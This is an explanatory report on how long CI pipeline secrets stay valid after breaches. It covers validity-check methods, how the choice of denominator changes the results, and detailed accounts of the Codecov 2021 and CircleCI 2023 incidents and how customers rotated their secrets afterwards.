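# How many exposed CI secrets stay valid after developer-platform breaches

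## What CI secrets are and how their validity is measured

Continuous integration (CI) is the practice of building and testing software automatically whenever a developer changes its code. The automated job that does this is a CI pipeline. A typical pipeline fetches the new code, installs the libraries the code depends on, compiles it and runs the tests. Many pipelines then release the result as a package for others to download or as a new version of a live service. To do this, the pipeline must log in to other systems, so it carries secrets, which are passwords, keys and tokens that give access to whoever holds them.

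Many organisations run their pipelines on the same few platforms and with the same ready-made tools. An attacker who breaks into one of these can copy the secrets of thousands of organisations at once. The damage depends on how many of those secrets still work a day, a month or several years later. Published figures for the share that still work range from less than 0.1% to more than 80%. They differ partly because some people cancelled their secrets faster than others, but a good deal of the difference comes from what the researchers counted and when they started counting.

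### Where a pipeline keeps its secrets

GitHub, a platform where developers store and share code, calls its CI service GitHub Actions and each automated job a workflow. Workflows often hold keys to cloud accounts and to package registries (public libraries, such as npm and PyPI, from which programmers download code), according to Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026). A pipeline needs these keys at many points between the first build and the final release. Teams end up copying them into configuration files, scripts, logs and other tools, according to *The top 5 sources of secret sprawl and how attackers exploit them*, a post by HashiCorp, which sells software for managing secrets.

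The platform usually keeps secrets in an encrypted store and passes them to the job as variables when the job starts. Encryption no longer protects them at that point, because the runner, the machine that executes the job, has to hold a secret in readable form to use it. A malicious program in the same job can look for the secret in the runner's memory. Secrets can also end up in logs if a command prints its own settings or an error report includes them. The security blogger christophetd calculates that if an organisation has ten long-lived credentials, each with a 0.01% chance of leaking on any given day, the chance that at least one leaks within two years is 52%.

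In November 2026, someone with stolen GitHub credentials began pushing a script of about 1,500 lines into other people's workflows. The security firm Aikido named the campaign wfx-loot. The script collected stored Actions secrets, cloud credential files and command histories. *Хакеры взломали 4800 аккаунтов GitHub, чтобы украсть учетные данные*, a Russian-language article on andreyex.ru, also lists environment variables, process memory and the files that workflows leave behind. Aikido counted 4,837 compromised accounts, which the attacker used to test 61,764 repositories (project folders) for write access. The script ran and sent secrets out in more than 1,800 of those repositories. Help Net Security reports that the attacker reversed the change and deleted the logs within a minute, so an owner may have no record of what the script took and has to treat every secret it could reach as stolen.

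In that campaign the attacker had to go from repository to repository, but altering a shared script affects every pipeline that fetches the current version. Few teams write every step of a pipeline themselves. They call scripts that others maintain, and each script runs inside the job, alongside the job's secrets. In 2021 an attacker altered such a script at Codecov, a service that measures how much of a program its tests cover. Codecov had published a software image containing a cloud credential, and the attacker used that credential to replace the company's install script with one that stole customers' data.

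A platform's own store of secrets is the other target. In June 2024 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, disclosed unauthorised access to the secrets of its Spaces service and advised affected users to replace them. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites this as an example of how hosted platforms concentrate credentials.

### Revocation, rotation, expiry and deletion

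A secret's issuer, the service that created it, determines whether it works. When someone presents a GitHub token, GitHub checks it against its own records and accepts or rejects it. Revoking a secret changes those records so that the issuer rejects it from then on. To rotate a secret, the owner creates a new one, installs it everywhere the pipeline used the old one, and revokes the old one. If the owner skips the last step, both secrets work, including the one the attacker has. A secret can also expire without anyone revoking it, because the issuer set an end date when it created the secret. For example, the token that GitHub generates for each workflow job stops working when the job finishes. A long-lived secret has no end date, or one too distant to matter, so it works until someone revokes it.

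Deleting a public file that contains a key does not invalidate the key, and the issuer goes on accepting it from anyone who saved a copy. The deleted file is often still available too, because Git, the system that most projects use to track changes, keeps every earlier version. The Turing Way's *What do you do if you inadvertently expose sensitive data on GitHub?* cites GitHub's own warning that old versions may stay reachable in clones, forks, cached pages and pull requests. Some developers rewrite the project's history to remove the key, but even this can fail on GitLab and Bitbucket, two rivals of GitHub. Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* describes versions that were removed from the history but that the website still displays to anyone who has their identifier. Malware that spread through GitHub in October 2026 searched each project's full history for credentials, according to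 Infosecurity Magazine's *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* (2026). HashiCorp's *Remediate leaked secrets* therefore recommends rotating the secret first and cleaning up the history afterwards.

Owners sometimes remove an exposed key from public view without revoking it, so a key's disappearance doesn't show that it has stopped working. El Yadmani, Gadyatskaya and Zhauniarovich (2025), in *The File That Contained the Keys Has Been Removed*, searched publicly readable cloud storage for working keys and reported 160 leaks to the owners. Over five months, the owners revoked the key in 70 cases and did nothing in 65. In the other 25, they hid the file or the whole storage folder but left the key working. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, found a similar gap when they searched the landing pages of roughly ten million websites and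 warned the owners of exposed keys. Two weeks later, the number of keys visible on the pages had fallen by 50%, from 1,405 to 706, but the number that issuers still accepted had fallen by only about 26%, from 1,175 to 865.

The wfx-loot script could rewrite the trust settings of an Amazon cloud account and add new sign-in credentials to applications on Microsoft's Azure. Both changes remain after every stolen secret is rotated, so an intruder can still have access when an organisation has revoked them all. A validity check on the stolen keys will not detect this access.

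### One request to the issuer

A validity check is a harmless request that carries the secret and shows whether the issuer accepts it. GitHub has published the version that its security team used during a nine-month clean-up of the company's own leaked secrets. The script sends one request, GET /user, which asks GitHub for the profile of the account behind the token. It then reads the three-digit status code that comes back with every web response:

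| Status code | What happened | Verdict on the token |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | GitHub accepted the token and returned the profile | Active |
| 401 | GitHub rejected the token | Invalid or revoked |
| 403 or 429 | GitHub blocked the request, or had received too many | Unknown |
| Any other | Something else went wrong | Unknown |

The "unknown" rows matter because an issuer can reject a tester's request for reasons unrelated to the secret, and a script that treats every rejection as proof of invalidity would record a working key as dead. When Demir and colleagues started their daily checks, they could confirm fewer keys than they could see on the pages, and they suspect that three services (Alibaba, Razorpay and Twilio) had blocked their address. GitHub's scanning product makes the same distinction. GitHub's *About evaluating alerts* uses the status "unknown" for both failed checks and token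 types that have no check, and describes these secrets as possibly active.

Credentials from other issuers require different requests. For Dropbox, El Yadmani and colleagues also relied on status codes 200 and 401. For Amazon Web Services (AWS), Demir and colleagues used a call that returns only the identity of the account that owns the key. Amazon's e-mail service has no such call, so El Yadmani and colleagues tried to log in and treated a refusal as proof that the credentials were invalid. Testers try to limit how intrusive their requests are. GitHub's *Validity checks* specifies read requests to the least intrusive address available, preferably one that returns no personal information. The security team that wrote the GET /user script made no follow-up requests to repositories or other private data.

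A status of 200 in response to a light request shows that a token grants some access, but not what it can access. A count of valid secrets therefore gives every working token the same weight. Demir and colleagues found 119 working GitHub tokens, one of which could access 3,496 repositories while others could access none.

### The still-valid share and its denominator

With enough of these checks one can calculate the still-valid share at time t:

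V(t) = (secrets valid at time t) / (secrets in the group)

To calculate the fraction of secrets that are still valid, researchers count the valid ones by sending requests and reading the response codes. They have used different denominators, which may include all exposed secrets, only those that can be checked, or only those that were valid when first tested.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a breach exposes 1,000 secrets. 700 are short-lived tokens that expire within a day, and 100 are of a kind nobody can check. The other 200 are long-lived keys, 120 of which still work after a month.

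| Group | Secrets in the group | Known to work after a month | V(one month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything exposed | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |
| Everything checkable | 900 | 120 | 13% |
| Everything valid at a first test on day two | 200 | 120 | 60% |

All three percentages are correct. The 12% is the share of all stolen secrets known to still work. The 60% reflects how slowly owners revoke long-lived keys that would otherwise keep working. Applying the 60% to the whole breach would give 600 working secrets instead of the 120 known to work. The 12% is a minimum because some of the 100 uncheckable secrets may still work. If all of them did, the true share would be 22%.

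The high figures that come from testing the same secrets twice should be grouped with the 60%, because they exclude secrets that had stopped working before the first check. Truffle Security, which sells secret scanning, reports that 80.9% of about 22,000 secrets that passed an initial check were still live six months later. GitGuardian, which also sells scanning tools, found that 64% of the valid secrets it detected in 2022 still worked in 2026.

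A measured validity rate can be low because most of the candidate strings were never secrets. Demir and colleagues tested about two million candidates and confirmed 1,748 as valid, or 0.09%. Nearly all the candidates came from a single search pattern for GitHub tokens, which matches any run of 40 hexadecimal characters, including session identifiers and file fingerprints. The Cloudflare pattern has the same fault. Excluding both services, 1,609 of about 7,500 candidates were valid, or 21%. For Telegram, whose tokens have a distinctive format, the rate was 85%. These percentages all come from one study using one method, and they have little to do with how quickly anyone revoked the exposed secrets.

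Duplicates cause a less obvious distortion. One advertising script, served from likr.tw, put the same key on thousands of websites, and Demir and colleagues logged 3,752 exposures from that source. Revoking that one key would look like a mass clean-up in a count of exposures but would barely change a count of distinct keys. For reasons like these, *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* treats a scanning company's totals as measurements that depend on the detector, the definition of a secret and the handling of duplicates, rather than as a census.

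### What validity checks miss

Some secrets have no validity check. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) puts the share at 46% of the leaked secrets that the company rates as critical. These are generic secrets such as plain passwords, private keys and home-made tokens. A GitHub token has a recognisable form and can be tested with its single issuer, but a password found in a script may belong to any of many databases, some of them behind a firewall. The uncheckable share in a typical pipeline may differ, because the 46% depends on GitGuardian's own rating of what is critical, and the company uses the figure to argue for the contextual analysis that it sells. Even so, some of the secrets that cannot be checked probably remain valid after a leak. A leaked private key, for example, has no central issuer that could cancel it, so the owner has to find every server that trusts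 it.

Secrets that stopped working before the first test are missing for a different reason. El Yadmani and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect keys that owners had already rotated, and Demir and colleagues likewise count only keys that were active when they tested them. Many of the Stripe, OpenAI and AWS candidates they discarded were well-formed keys that someone had already revoked or replaced. GitHub automatically revokes its own tokens when they turn up in public repositories, so the fastest revocations rarely enter a sample. These omissions make owners look slower than they are, and the bias grows with the delay before the first test. In the invented breach, suppose the first test took place on day ten, when owners had already revoked 40 of the 200 long-lived keys. The group would shrink to 160, the same 120 would still be valid after a month, and the still-valid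 share would rise from 60% to 75% with no change in owners' behavior.

Legal risk also keeps outsiders from testing leaked secrets. Logging in with someone else's leaked password just to see whether it works probably counts as attempted unauthorised access in most legal systems, according to *Validating password dumps* (2016), a post by Jisc, which runs the British university network. Some countries excuse a tester who means no harm, but the UK's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 had no such defence. In May 2026 the British government announced a reform to protect researchers, The Record reported. The Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2024) lists eight main areas of US law that can create risk for security researchers. Using a token to request a profile page is much less intrusive than logging in to someone's mailbox, but GitHub's security team still brought in its privacy and legal colleagues before testing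 tokens that might belong to customers.

Researchers respond by limiting what they test, or by not testing. Demir and colleagues recognised 557 types of credential but checked keys for only 14 services. El Yadmani and colleagues obtained approval from an ethics committee and chose only types they could check without side effects. *The Silent Spill* (2026), a study of private data in publicly archived web addresses, used none of the exposed keys it found, so it is unknown how many still worked. A key's owner can test it freely, and its issuer can look up its status without sending any request. Companies with no obligation to publish therefore hold the most complete evidence on whether exposed keys stay valid.

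## 2021: Codecov, a breach after which nobody counted the surviving secrets

Codecov's customers used a script called the Bash Uploader to send test results from their pipelines to Codecov. Many pipelines downloaded a fresh copy each time they ran and executed it immediately. According to Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021), the attacker first altered the script on 31 January 2021, and the altered version was online during 108 separate periods until 1 April.

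The attacker added a single line to the script. It ran `env`, which prints all of a job's environment variables, including any secrets, and sent the output and the address of the project's repository to a server outside Codecov. The request had a half-second timeout, and the line treated any failure as a success, so the pipeline finished normally whether or not the theft worked. Codecov's add-ons for GitHub Actions and two other CI services, CircleCI and Bitrise, used the same script and exposed variables in the same way.

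The day after the disclosure, Barnard and Condon, in *Codecov Discloses Supply Chain Compromise*, listed what such variables might contain, including Amazon cloud keys, passwords, authentication tokens and the deploy keys that give machines access to repositories. How much a customer exposed depended on how it ran its pipelines. A project that ran its CI in a public repository probably had little of value in its variables, according to Snyk's *Responsible disclosure* (2021), an account of a podcast with Codecov's chief executive and chief technology officer. Pipelines for private code often held much more. In a comment on Sampaio's *Bug 1951025* (2021), Jason Shepherd of the Linux company Red Hat explained that the script could not have sent anything out of the company's internal build system, because that system had no outbound internet connection.

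A customer discovered the theft on the morning of 1 April by calculating the script's checksum, a short fingerprint that changes whenever a file changes, and finding that it differed from the one on GitHub. Codecov removed the added line that day and told its customers on 15 April.

### Seventy-four days, then an instruction to run one command

The attacker had therefore held a secret stolen on 31 January for 74 days before its owner heard of the breach. For one stolen on 1 April, the delay was 14 days. Codecov said it used those two weeks to investigate with outside experts so it could give customers accurate information. At least one customer's code was copied during that time, as described below.

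According to Snyk, Codecov emailed the notice to the addresses it had on file, but most users had signed in through another service and Codecov had no address for them. Codecov relied on banners inside its application and on press coverage to reach the rest.

Codecov told customers to run `env` in every pipeline that had used the uploader and check the output for anything sensitive. It told them to invalidate any credentials they found, create new ones and review how the old ones had been used. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, repeated this advice in *Codecov Releases Security Update* and also recommended revoking and reissuing any certificates that might have been exposed.

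`env` shows only what a pipeline holds on the day someone runs it. If a team had moved a key out of the pipeline in March without revoking it, the command would not list the key in April, although the attacker might have it. The output also doesn't show where else a key is used, which an owner needs to know before revoking it. Codecov had the same difficulty when it replaced its own keys. Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021) describes it as still very hard to answer questions such as when a key was generated, where it is used and how to revoke it. The company built an internal tool to keep track.

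On 29 April, two weeks after the notice and 88 days after the first theft, Codecov began showing customers who logged in which of their repositories were affected and the names of variables that had probably leaked. It had obtained a partial set of the stolen variables, with the values blacked out. For a team that did not know what its pipelines had held in February, this was the first outside evidence of what to revoke. CISA's *Codecov Releases New Detections for Supply Chain Compromise* urged all Codecov users to log in and look. Codecov called the set "non-exhaustive", so a variable missing from it could still have leaked. Red Hat was still investigating whether the breach had affected builds outside its internal system, according to Shepherd's comment of 28 April.

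### What named customers reported

Only a few customers publicly described what happened to their secrets. HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2021-12* (2021) gives the most detailed timeline. Mercari (2021), which runs a Japanese marketplace app, and the cyber-insurance company Coalition, in its *Incident report in response to the recent Codecov breach*, give dates for the intruder's activity. The security firm Rapid7 (2021) and three software companies, Twilio, Confluent and Atlassian (2021), published shorter statements. The workplace software company monday.com disclosed its case in a stock-market filing, quoted in Tech Newsday's *Codecov Hackers Accessed Monday.com Source Code* (2021).

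| Company | What was exposed | When the company replaced it | What the intruder did |
|---|---|---|---|
| HashiCorp | Key for signing releases, and other secrets | Signing key by 22 April | No misuse found |
| Mercari | Credentials in its CI system, then more in its source code | Began 16 April, finished by 21 May | Read source code from 31 January, and repeatedly from 13 to 18 April |
| Coalition | Read-only GitHub token, then secrets in repositories | After 22 April | Copied repositories on 12 April |
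| Twilio | GitHub token and other CI secrets, then secrets in repositories | First round on learning of the breach, second after 22 April | Copied repositories before Codecov's notice |
| Rapid7 | Credentials in repositories for internal tools | By 13 May | Read those repositories |
| Confluent | Credentials exposed through Codecov | No date given | Read private repositories |
| Atlassian | A small number of variables | No date given | No misuse found |
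| monday.com (Tech Newsday) | Source code and a list of customers' web addresses | No date given | Read the source code |

At least one secret stolen from Mercari still worked after Codecov announced the breach on 15 April. Mercari began revoking its CI credentials the next day, but someone was still using stolen credentials to read its code on GitHub on 18 April. The altered script had stopped running by 1 April, so the credentials used on 18 April had been stolen at least 17 days earlier. Mercari learned of the intrusion on 23 April, when GitHub alerted it. It saw no further access after revoking the credentials involved, but its statement doesn't say when it revoked them, so the intruder may have lost access on 18 April or may have chosen to stop.

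A secret can stay valid because its owner no longer uses the service that holds it, as happened at Coalition. The company had stopped using Codecov, but a token that Codecov had used to read its GitHub account still worked. The intruder copied a set of Coalition's repositories on 12 April, eleven days after Codecov discovered the breach and three days before it told anyone. Coalition started its incident response on 22 April, after an alert from GitHub.

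Several of these companies then had to replace a second group of secrets, because the intruder had used a stolen token to copy source code that contained more credentials. Mercari found credentials in its code even though its rules forbade storing them on GitHub. Twilio had rotated its exposed pipeline secrets as soon as it heard of the breach, and after GitHub's alert it searched the copied repositories and rotated every secret it found. Rapid7 had used the uploader on only one CI server, which built internal tools, but still had to replace credentials from the repositories that the intruder read.

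Running `env` would not have revealed any of these, because it lists a pipeline's variables, not the contents of the code. Codecov's notice did warn that the attacker might have reached any application code the stolen credentials could open. Still, the number of exposed secrets kept growing after Codecov repaired the script. A password in one of Coalition's repositories was exposed on 12 April, eleven days after the repair.

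The harm was limited in the cases on record. Mercari had the largest loss, 27,927 records containing personal information about users, business partners and employees, some dating from 2013. In its final report in August 2021, Mercari said it had found no damage from misuse of the data. Twilio lost the email addresses of a small number of customers.

The intruder got into source code at six of the eight companies in the table, but that 75% can't be used to estimate how many stolen secrets worked across Codecov's customers, because a company whose stolen tokens had already expired had little reason to publish anything. GitHub could also detect suspicious use of its own tokens, and its alerts brought successful intrusions to light, while a customer whose database password had been stolen might never have received a warning. The Record's *Security firm Rapid7 says Codecov hackers accessed some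 of its source code* reported a month after the disclosure that few companies had admitted to being affected. Confluent put the number of affected customers at more than 1,000, and Codecov had once claimed more than 29,000 companies as users on a web page it later deleted, according to SecurityWeek.

### HashiCorp's signing key

A single issuer could revoke most of the credentials in the table. But the breach also exposed a private key that HashiCorp used to sign its software, and no issuer could revoke that key for the company.

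When HashiCorp releases a program, it publishes a list of the files' checksums, signed with its private key. A user who downloads the program checks the signature with HashiCorp's public key, then compares the file's checksum with the one on the list. Anyone who holds the private key can sign a list for a malicious program, which will then pass both checks. An attacker would still have to get the malicious file to users, for example through a copy of the download site, so HashiCorp reminded customers to download only from its official address.

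HashiCorp started its response on 15 April. By 22 April it had done the following:

1. It created a new pair of keys and published the public one.
2. It checked that nobody had tampered with its existing releases, by examining logs, signatures and storage records and comparing files with copies known to be good.
3. It signed most of those releases again with the new key. Otherwise, users who trusted only the new key would have had to reject genuine older downloads.
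4. It revoked the old key and announced the change.

Users who checked signatures by hand or with a script still had to install the new public key. Terraform, HashiCorp's program for setting up cloud infrastructure, downloads add-ons automatically and checks their signatures itself, so the program also had to be updated. On 26 April, HashiCorp released new Terraform binaries that used the new key and recommended upgrades for five version lines, from 0.11 to 0.15. Any copy that users didn't upgrade would have kept checking signatures against the old key.

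HashiCorp found no evidence that anyone had misused the key or altered its software, and it closed the initial investigation on 4 May. If the attacker took the key on the first day of the breach, it stayed valid for 81 days after the theft, and HashiCorp knew about the breach for only the last seven. Seven days is quick for a key that so many outsiders relied on. After the CircleCI breach of 2023, HashiCorp replaced a different signing key and scheduled the old key's revocation for three months after it introduced the new one (*HCSEC-2023-01*, 2023).

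A signing key like this is hard to count when calculating the share of secrets that are still valid. After 22 April, HashiCorp's old key remained valid only for users who had not acted on the revocation, so a tester could not have determined its status with one request.

### Hundreds of networks, but no count of secrets

Within about a week of the notice, investigators told Reuters that the attackers had entered hundreds of customers' networks (*Codecov hackers breached hundreds of restricted customer sites*). TechRadar's *Codecov hackers infiltrate hundreds of customer networks* reports that the attackers had automated the copying of credentials, citing investigators at the FBI's San Francisco office.

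If the investigators were right, a large number of stolen secrets worked when the attackers tried them. The report gives no dates for the intrusions, so it cannot show how many secrets still worked after 15 April. Some intrusions may have happened in February, when no customer knew there was anything to revoke. The report also counts networks instead of secrets. An intruder needs only one working token to enter, so a company that had revoked 29 of its 30 stolen secrets would count the same as a company that had revoked none. The number of networks the attackers tried and failed to enter is also unknown.

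No published study appears to have measured how many secrets Codecov's customers rotated, or how many were still valid at any date after the notice. Neither Codecov's reports nor CISA's alerts give either figure.

No one, except perhaps the attacker, ever had all the data needed for a full count. The script ran on customers' machines and sent the variables straight to the attacker's server, bypassing Codecov. Codecov later obtained a partial set with the values redacted, and nobody can test a key from its name alone. Customers and issuers could check their own secrets only if they knew which ones the attacker had. Even the attacker's collection would have needed cleaning, because each pipeline run sent the same secrets again, along with ordinary settings such as folder names and software versions.

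GitHub and Codecov could each have published partial figures, but there is no sign that either did. GitHub had traced suspicious activity closely enough to warn individual customers, so it could have reported how many of the tokens it linked to the attacker still worked on 15 April and how many still worked a month later. Codecov could have asked the customers on its list of affected organisations what they had revoked and when.

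## 2023: CircleCI, where the platform rotated in days and a customer took a month

CircleCI runs other companies' pipelines on its own machines. It had more than a million users when an attacker broke in at the end of 2022, according to SC Media (2023). The attacker copied customers' secrets from the databases where CircleCI stored them between jobs, whereas Codecov's attacker had collected secrets from jobs as they ran. CircleCI could therefore look up much of what had been stolen and get some of the tokens cancelled without waiting for its customers.

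CircleCI (2023) published its incident report on 13 January. Malware on an engineer's laptop had stolen a login session that had already passed two-factor authentication, and the attacker used that session to reach production systems. On 22 December 2022 the attacker copied customers' environment variables, tokens and keys. CircleCI had encrypted all of this data on disk, but its software needs the decryption keys in memory to pass secrets to jobs, and the attacker extracted those decryption keys from a running process.

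A customer noticed suspicious use of a GitHub token on 29 December and told CircleCI. The company notified all its customers at 02:30 UTC on 5 January (the evening of 4 January in California). By then the attacker had held the secrets for two weeks, compared with up to 74 days at Codecov.

### Tokens that CircleCI and its partners could cancel

CircleCI revoked the stolen tokens that gave access to CircleCI itself. Others were OAuth tokens, which customers grant so that CircleCI can act on their accounts at code hosts such as GitHub or Bitbucket. CircleCI replaced these with help from GitHub and Atlassian, which owns Bitbucket.

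| Token | Work started (UTC) | Work finished (UTC) | Days from theft to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| CircleCI project tokens | No time given | 5 January, 03:26 | 14 |
| CircleCI personal tokens | No time given | 6 January, 05:00 | 15 |
| Bitbucket OAuth tokens | 6 January, 06:40 | 6 January, 10:15 | 15 |
| GitHub OAuth tokens | 31 December, 04:00 | 7 January, 07:30 | 16 |

Rotating the Bitbucket tokens took 3 hours 35 minutes, while rotating the GitHub tokens took just over seven days. GitHub limits how many requests a client can send in a given time, and the job was slow even though GitHub worked with CircleCI to raise the limit. Atlassian expired every Bitbucket token on its own side, and users got new ones when they next logged in. This difference in method probably explains much of the difference in time, but CircleCI didn't publish how many tokens of either kind there were.

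The attacker had held the Bitbucket tokens for 15 days when Atlassian expired them, and the last GitHub tokens for 16 days when CircleCI rotated them. The GitHub rotation took longer, but CircleCI started it five days before first telling customers about the breach, which made up for most of the delay.

For the GitHub tokens, we can estimate the share that stayed valid. *CircleCI security alert* (Zuber, 2023), a series of updates from the company's chief technology officer, put the rotation at 99% complete at 23:00 UTC on 6 January. If rotating a token also revoked the old one, about 1% of the old tokens still worked that evening and none did by the next morning. No comparable figure exists for anything else the attacker took.

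### Keys that only their owners could replace

The other secrets gave access to systems outside CircleCI, such as cloud accounts, package registries and customers' own servers. On 6 January, Zuber reminded customers to rotate each of these secrets at its source, because removing it from CircleCI did not invalidate it.

Leonid Belkind, the technology chief of the software company Torq, told SC Media that each new credential needs exactly the same permissions as the old one to keep the pipeline running. He said it is a huge job to identify who can and should make each change and then ensure that every change is made. One British user was still replacing credentials at 4 a.m., according to TechTarget's *CircleCI incident adds to SecOps toil*. Engineers at a fast-growing company described in Gergely's *CircleCI's unnoticed holiday security breach* (2023) shut down every pipeline and spent a few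 days building a rotation system because they had never had one. Cloudsmith, which hosts software packages and already rotated its secrets regularly, replaced every secret in its pipelines right after the disclosure.

AWS had issued many of the stolen keys and could in principle have disabled them, but it warned their owners instead. When SC Media first asked whether AWS would help, a spokesperson sent a link to a page on "shared responsibility", under which AWS secures only its own infrastructure. Two days later, AWS was emailing customers lists of the keys that might have leaked, SC Media reported in *CircleCI working with AWS to identify, rotate tokens possibly impacted by breach*. CircleCI says the mailing ended on 12 January, a week after the disclosure and three weeks after the theft.

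Switching off thousands of production keys would break many live services, so AWS had a reason to leave the decision to the owners. Still, the lists are the closest thing this breach produced to a denominator for calculating the share of exposed keys that stayed valid. AWS knew which keys were on them and could have checked a month later how many it still accepted. Neither company appears to have published even the number of keys.

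### The Ministry of Justice's 28 days

The UK Ministry of Justice's *Incident on 2023-01-05* (2023) is the most detailed account of one customer's clean-up. The ministry's teams run their applications on a shared cluster of machines called the Cloud Platform, where each application has its own partition, or namespace. To let CircleCI release new versions, a team created a service account (a login for programs) in its namespace and set its permissions. Some of these accounts could read every secret in the namespace.

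The ministry's engineers then discovered that teams had shared service accounts between namespaces, which exposed more of the cluster than they had first thought. Some of the secrets within reach were of unknown kinds. The engineers decided to rotate every secret used in the cluster, whether or not its application had anything to do with CircleCI, and divided the work into five phases:

1. Rotate the keys of all service accounts with names beginning "circle-", then those of all other service accounts, including the ones that reach AWS through a role instead of a stored key.
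2. Rotate all AWS keys in namespaces that had a CircleCI service account.
3. Rotate all AWS keys in the remaining namespaces.
4. Publish guidance so that teams could rotate all the other secrets in their namespaces, along with AWS keys created through one of the platform's own modules.
5. Clean up any other access keys in the AWS account that nobody managed through code.

The ministry recorded a repair time of 673 hours 34 minutes, or about 28 days. Its timestamps, from 08:56 on 5 January to 10:30 on 1 February, give 649 hours 34 minutes, exactly one day less. Two of the timestamps also have the wrong year, so the extra day is probably due to an error in the start date. Either way, the repair ended 41 days after the theft.

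Most of the ministry's secrets probably did not stay valid for all 41 days. The engineers began with the accounts most likely to have leaked, and those keys may have stopped working within days, but the public record has no dates for the separate phases. Some passwords may have worked for longer than 41 days, because the fourth phase consisted of telling teams what to do, and an engineer could close the incident on 1 February before every team had followed the guidance. The record also doesn't give the number of secrets, so the project's 28-day length doesn't show what share of them were still valid on any given day.

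The ministry's listed follow-up actions included giving applications access to AWS through roles, which supply temporary credentials, so that it would have fewer stored keys to replace next time.

### Signing keys that companies kept valid on purpose

Most of the other customers who published dates did so because their signing keys had been exposed. A company can replace a database password without telling anyone, but it has to tell users when it changes the key they use to verify its software. The public accounts therefore overrepresent signing keys, which are unusually slow to retire.

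HashiCorp had three signing keys in CircleCI. It revoked the Windows key on 5 January. Windows could still accept programs signed before then because each carried a trusted timestamp of its signing, and the key was due to expire two weeks later anyway. Revoking the Apple certificate, however, would stop every program signed with it from starting. HashiCorp therefore introduced a new certificate on 23 January and left the old one valid for three more months so that users could download replacements. It treated its Linux key the same way, and said it would revoke both early if it saw signs of misuse.

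InfluxData's *Linux Package Signing Key Rotation* (2023) set out a similar timetable for the key that signs the database company's Linux packages. The Falco project, which develops an open-source security tool, revoked its old key within two weeks of the disclosure (Falco, 2023). OpenNMS, a network-monitoring project, had no evidence of a leak but switched keys on 27 February. According to RangerRick (2023) in *Mandatory GPG Key Rotation for Meridian and Horizon*, the project had never documented how to rotate its keys and used the breach as an occasion to do so.

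Grafana Labs (2023), which makes monitoring dashboards, no longer used CircleCI for its pipelines, but its old account still held two of its signing keys. It revoked the key for its Linux packages and published a file containing both the revocation notice and the new key. Some package managers could not process the two together, so the company had to replace the file with one that held only the new key. It stopped making the signatures that the second key was used for, because few users checked them.

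| Organisation | Key | Old key revoked | Days after theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| HashiCorp | Windows signing key | 5 January | 14 |
| Grafana Labs | Linux package key | By 13 January | 22 at most |
| Falco | Package key | By 18 January | 27 at most |
| OpenNMS (RangerRick) | Package keys | New keys planned for 27 February, no revocation date | At least 67 for the switch |
| HashiCorp | Linux package key and Apple certificate | 24 April | 123 |
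| InfluxData | Linux package key | Planned for 27 April | 126 |

HashiCorp's Apple certificate was still valid in March because the company had weighed the risk of a forged signature against the certainty of breaking its customers' software. A tester who checked the certificate then might have blamed neglect. Exposure can also continue after the revocation date. Datadog (2023), another monitoring company, found a single secret in its CircleCI account, an old signing key stored with its passphrase. It asked customers to check their Linux machines one by one and remove the key from any that still trusted it, so the key may have kept working on machines that nobody checked.

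### Secrets that customers could not find

A customer could rotate all its secrets only if it knew what it had stored. On the CircleCI forum, a member of a security team with hundreds of repositories asked for a script to list every secret, because the team could not otherwise be sure it had rotated them all. CircleCI had none, so customers wrote and posted their own. According to CircleCI's own account, *Discuss forum builds community out of crisis* (Harris, 2023), the company's engineers developed two of these scripts into an official tool within the day. TechTarget reports that CircleCI released the tool at around 7 p.m. Eastern time on 5 January, some 21 hours after it had told everyone to rotate "any and all secrets" immediately.

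The tool listed the secrets' names, locations and dates, but not their values, and its first version missed some secrets. Customers on the CircleCI forum found that when they stopped building a project and later set it up again, its old variables came back. Variables also survived when someone renamed a repository, and a customer could see them only by typing the right address or restoring the repository's old name. One customer had hundreds of renamed, archived or deleted repositories. Another asked what to do about a project that former employees had abandoned years earlier. A third had deleted the configuration file that connected a project to the service and found the project's variables still in place.

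Some owners first learned that such a key existed from the AWS email. In *Delete CircleCI's invisible AWS credentials*, the developer sot528 describes receiving a notice about a key that did not seem to be registered with CircleCI. CircleCI still stored the key in an old AWS setting, part of a discontinued feature, but no longer displayed it. Keys like this are likely to be among the longest-lived, because even an owner who follows every instruction and works through the whole list will miss them. CircleCI extended its tool to variables from renamed and deleted projects on 13 March, 81 days after the theft.

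On 9 January the company added a second aid, a field called `updated_at`, which recorded when someone had last changed each variable in a context, a group of variables that several projects share. Until then, customers could see when a variable was created but not whether a colleague had since replaced its value. Schmitt (2023), in *New CircleCI features for secure secrets management*, presents the field as a way to verify that a secret has been successfully rotated. However, the field can confirm only that someone changed the stored value, because the date updates even if nobody has revoked the old key.

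CircleCI and GitHub identified the same SSH key, a credential that lets one machine log in to another, by different fingerprints. Customers therefore could not easily match the entries on one site with those on the other until CircleCI added GitHub's format. Users of other platforms can also face a difficult search for secrets. A user of GitLab, a CircleCI competitor, asked GitLab for a similar listing tool, arguing that searching by hand after a breach would be slow and error-prone.

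### Decoys that fired, and "fewer than 5 customers"

Direct evidence that the attacker used the stolen keys comes mainly from canary tokens, which are decoy secrets that no real program uses. If someone tries one, its owner can assume it was stolen. The security engineer Daniel Hückmann had put a decoy AWS key in his CircleCI account. *Supply chain security incident at CircleCI* (Moisset, 2023) reports that he received an email alert on 27 December that someone had tried it. That was five days after the theft and eight days before CircleCI told its customers. The Stack (2023) reported that other customers had also seen decoys triggered, but did not say how many.

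Hückmann published the IP address that the request came from. It is not among the eight that CircleCI later linked to the attacker, but an attacker can easily test keys from another machine. If the attacker did set off the alarm, the encryption had actually failed, not just "potentially" as CircleCI put it. In that case, even customers who rotated everything on the night of the disclosure were more than a week late.

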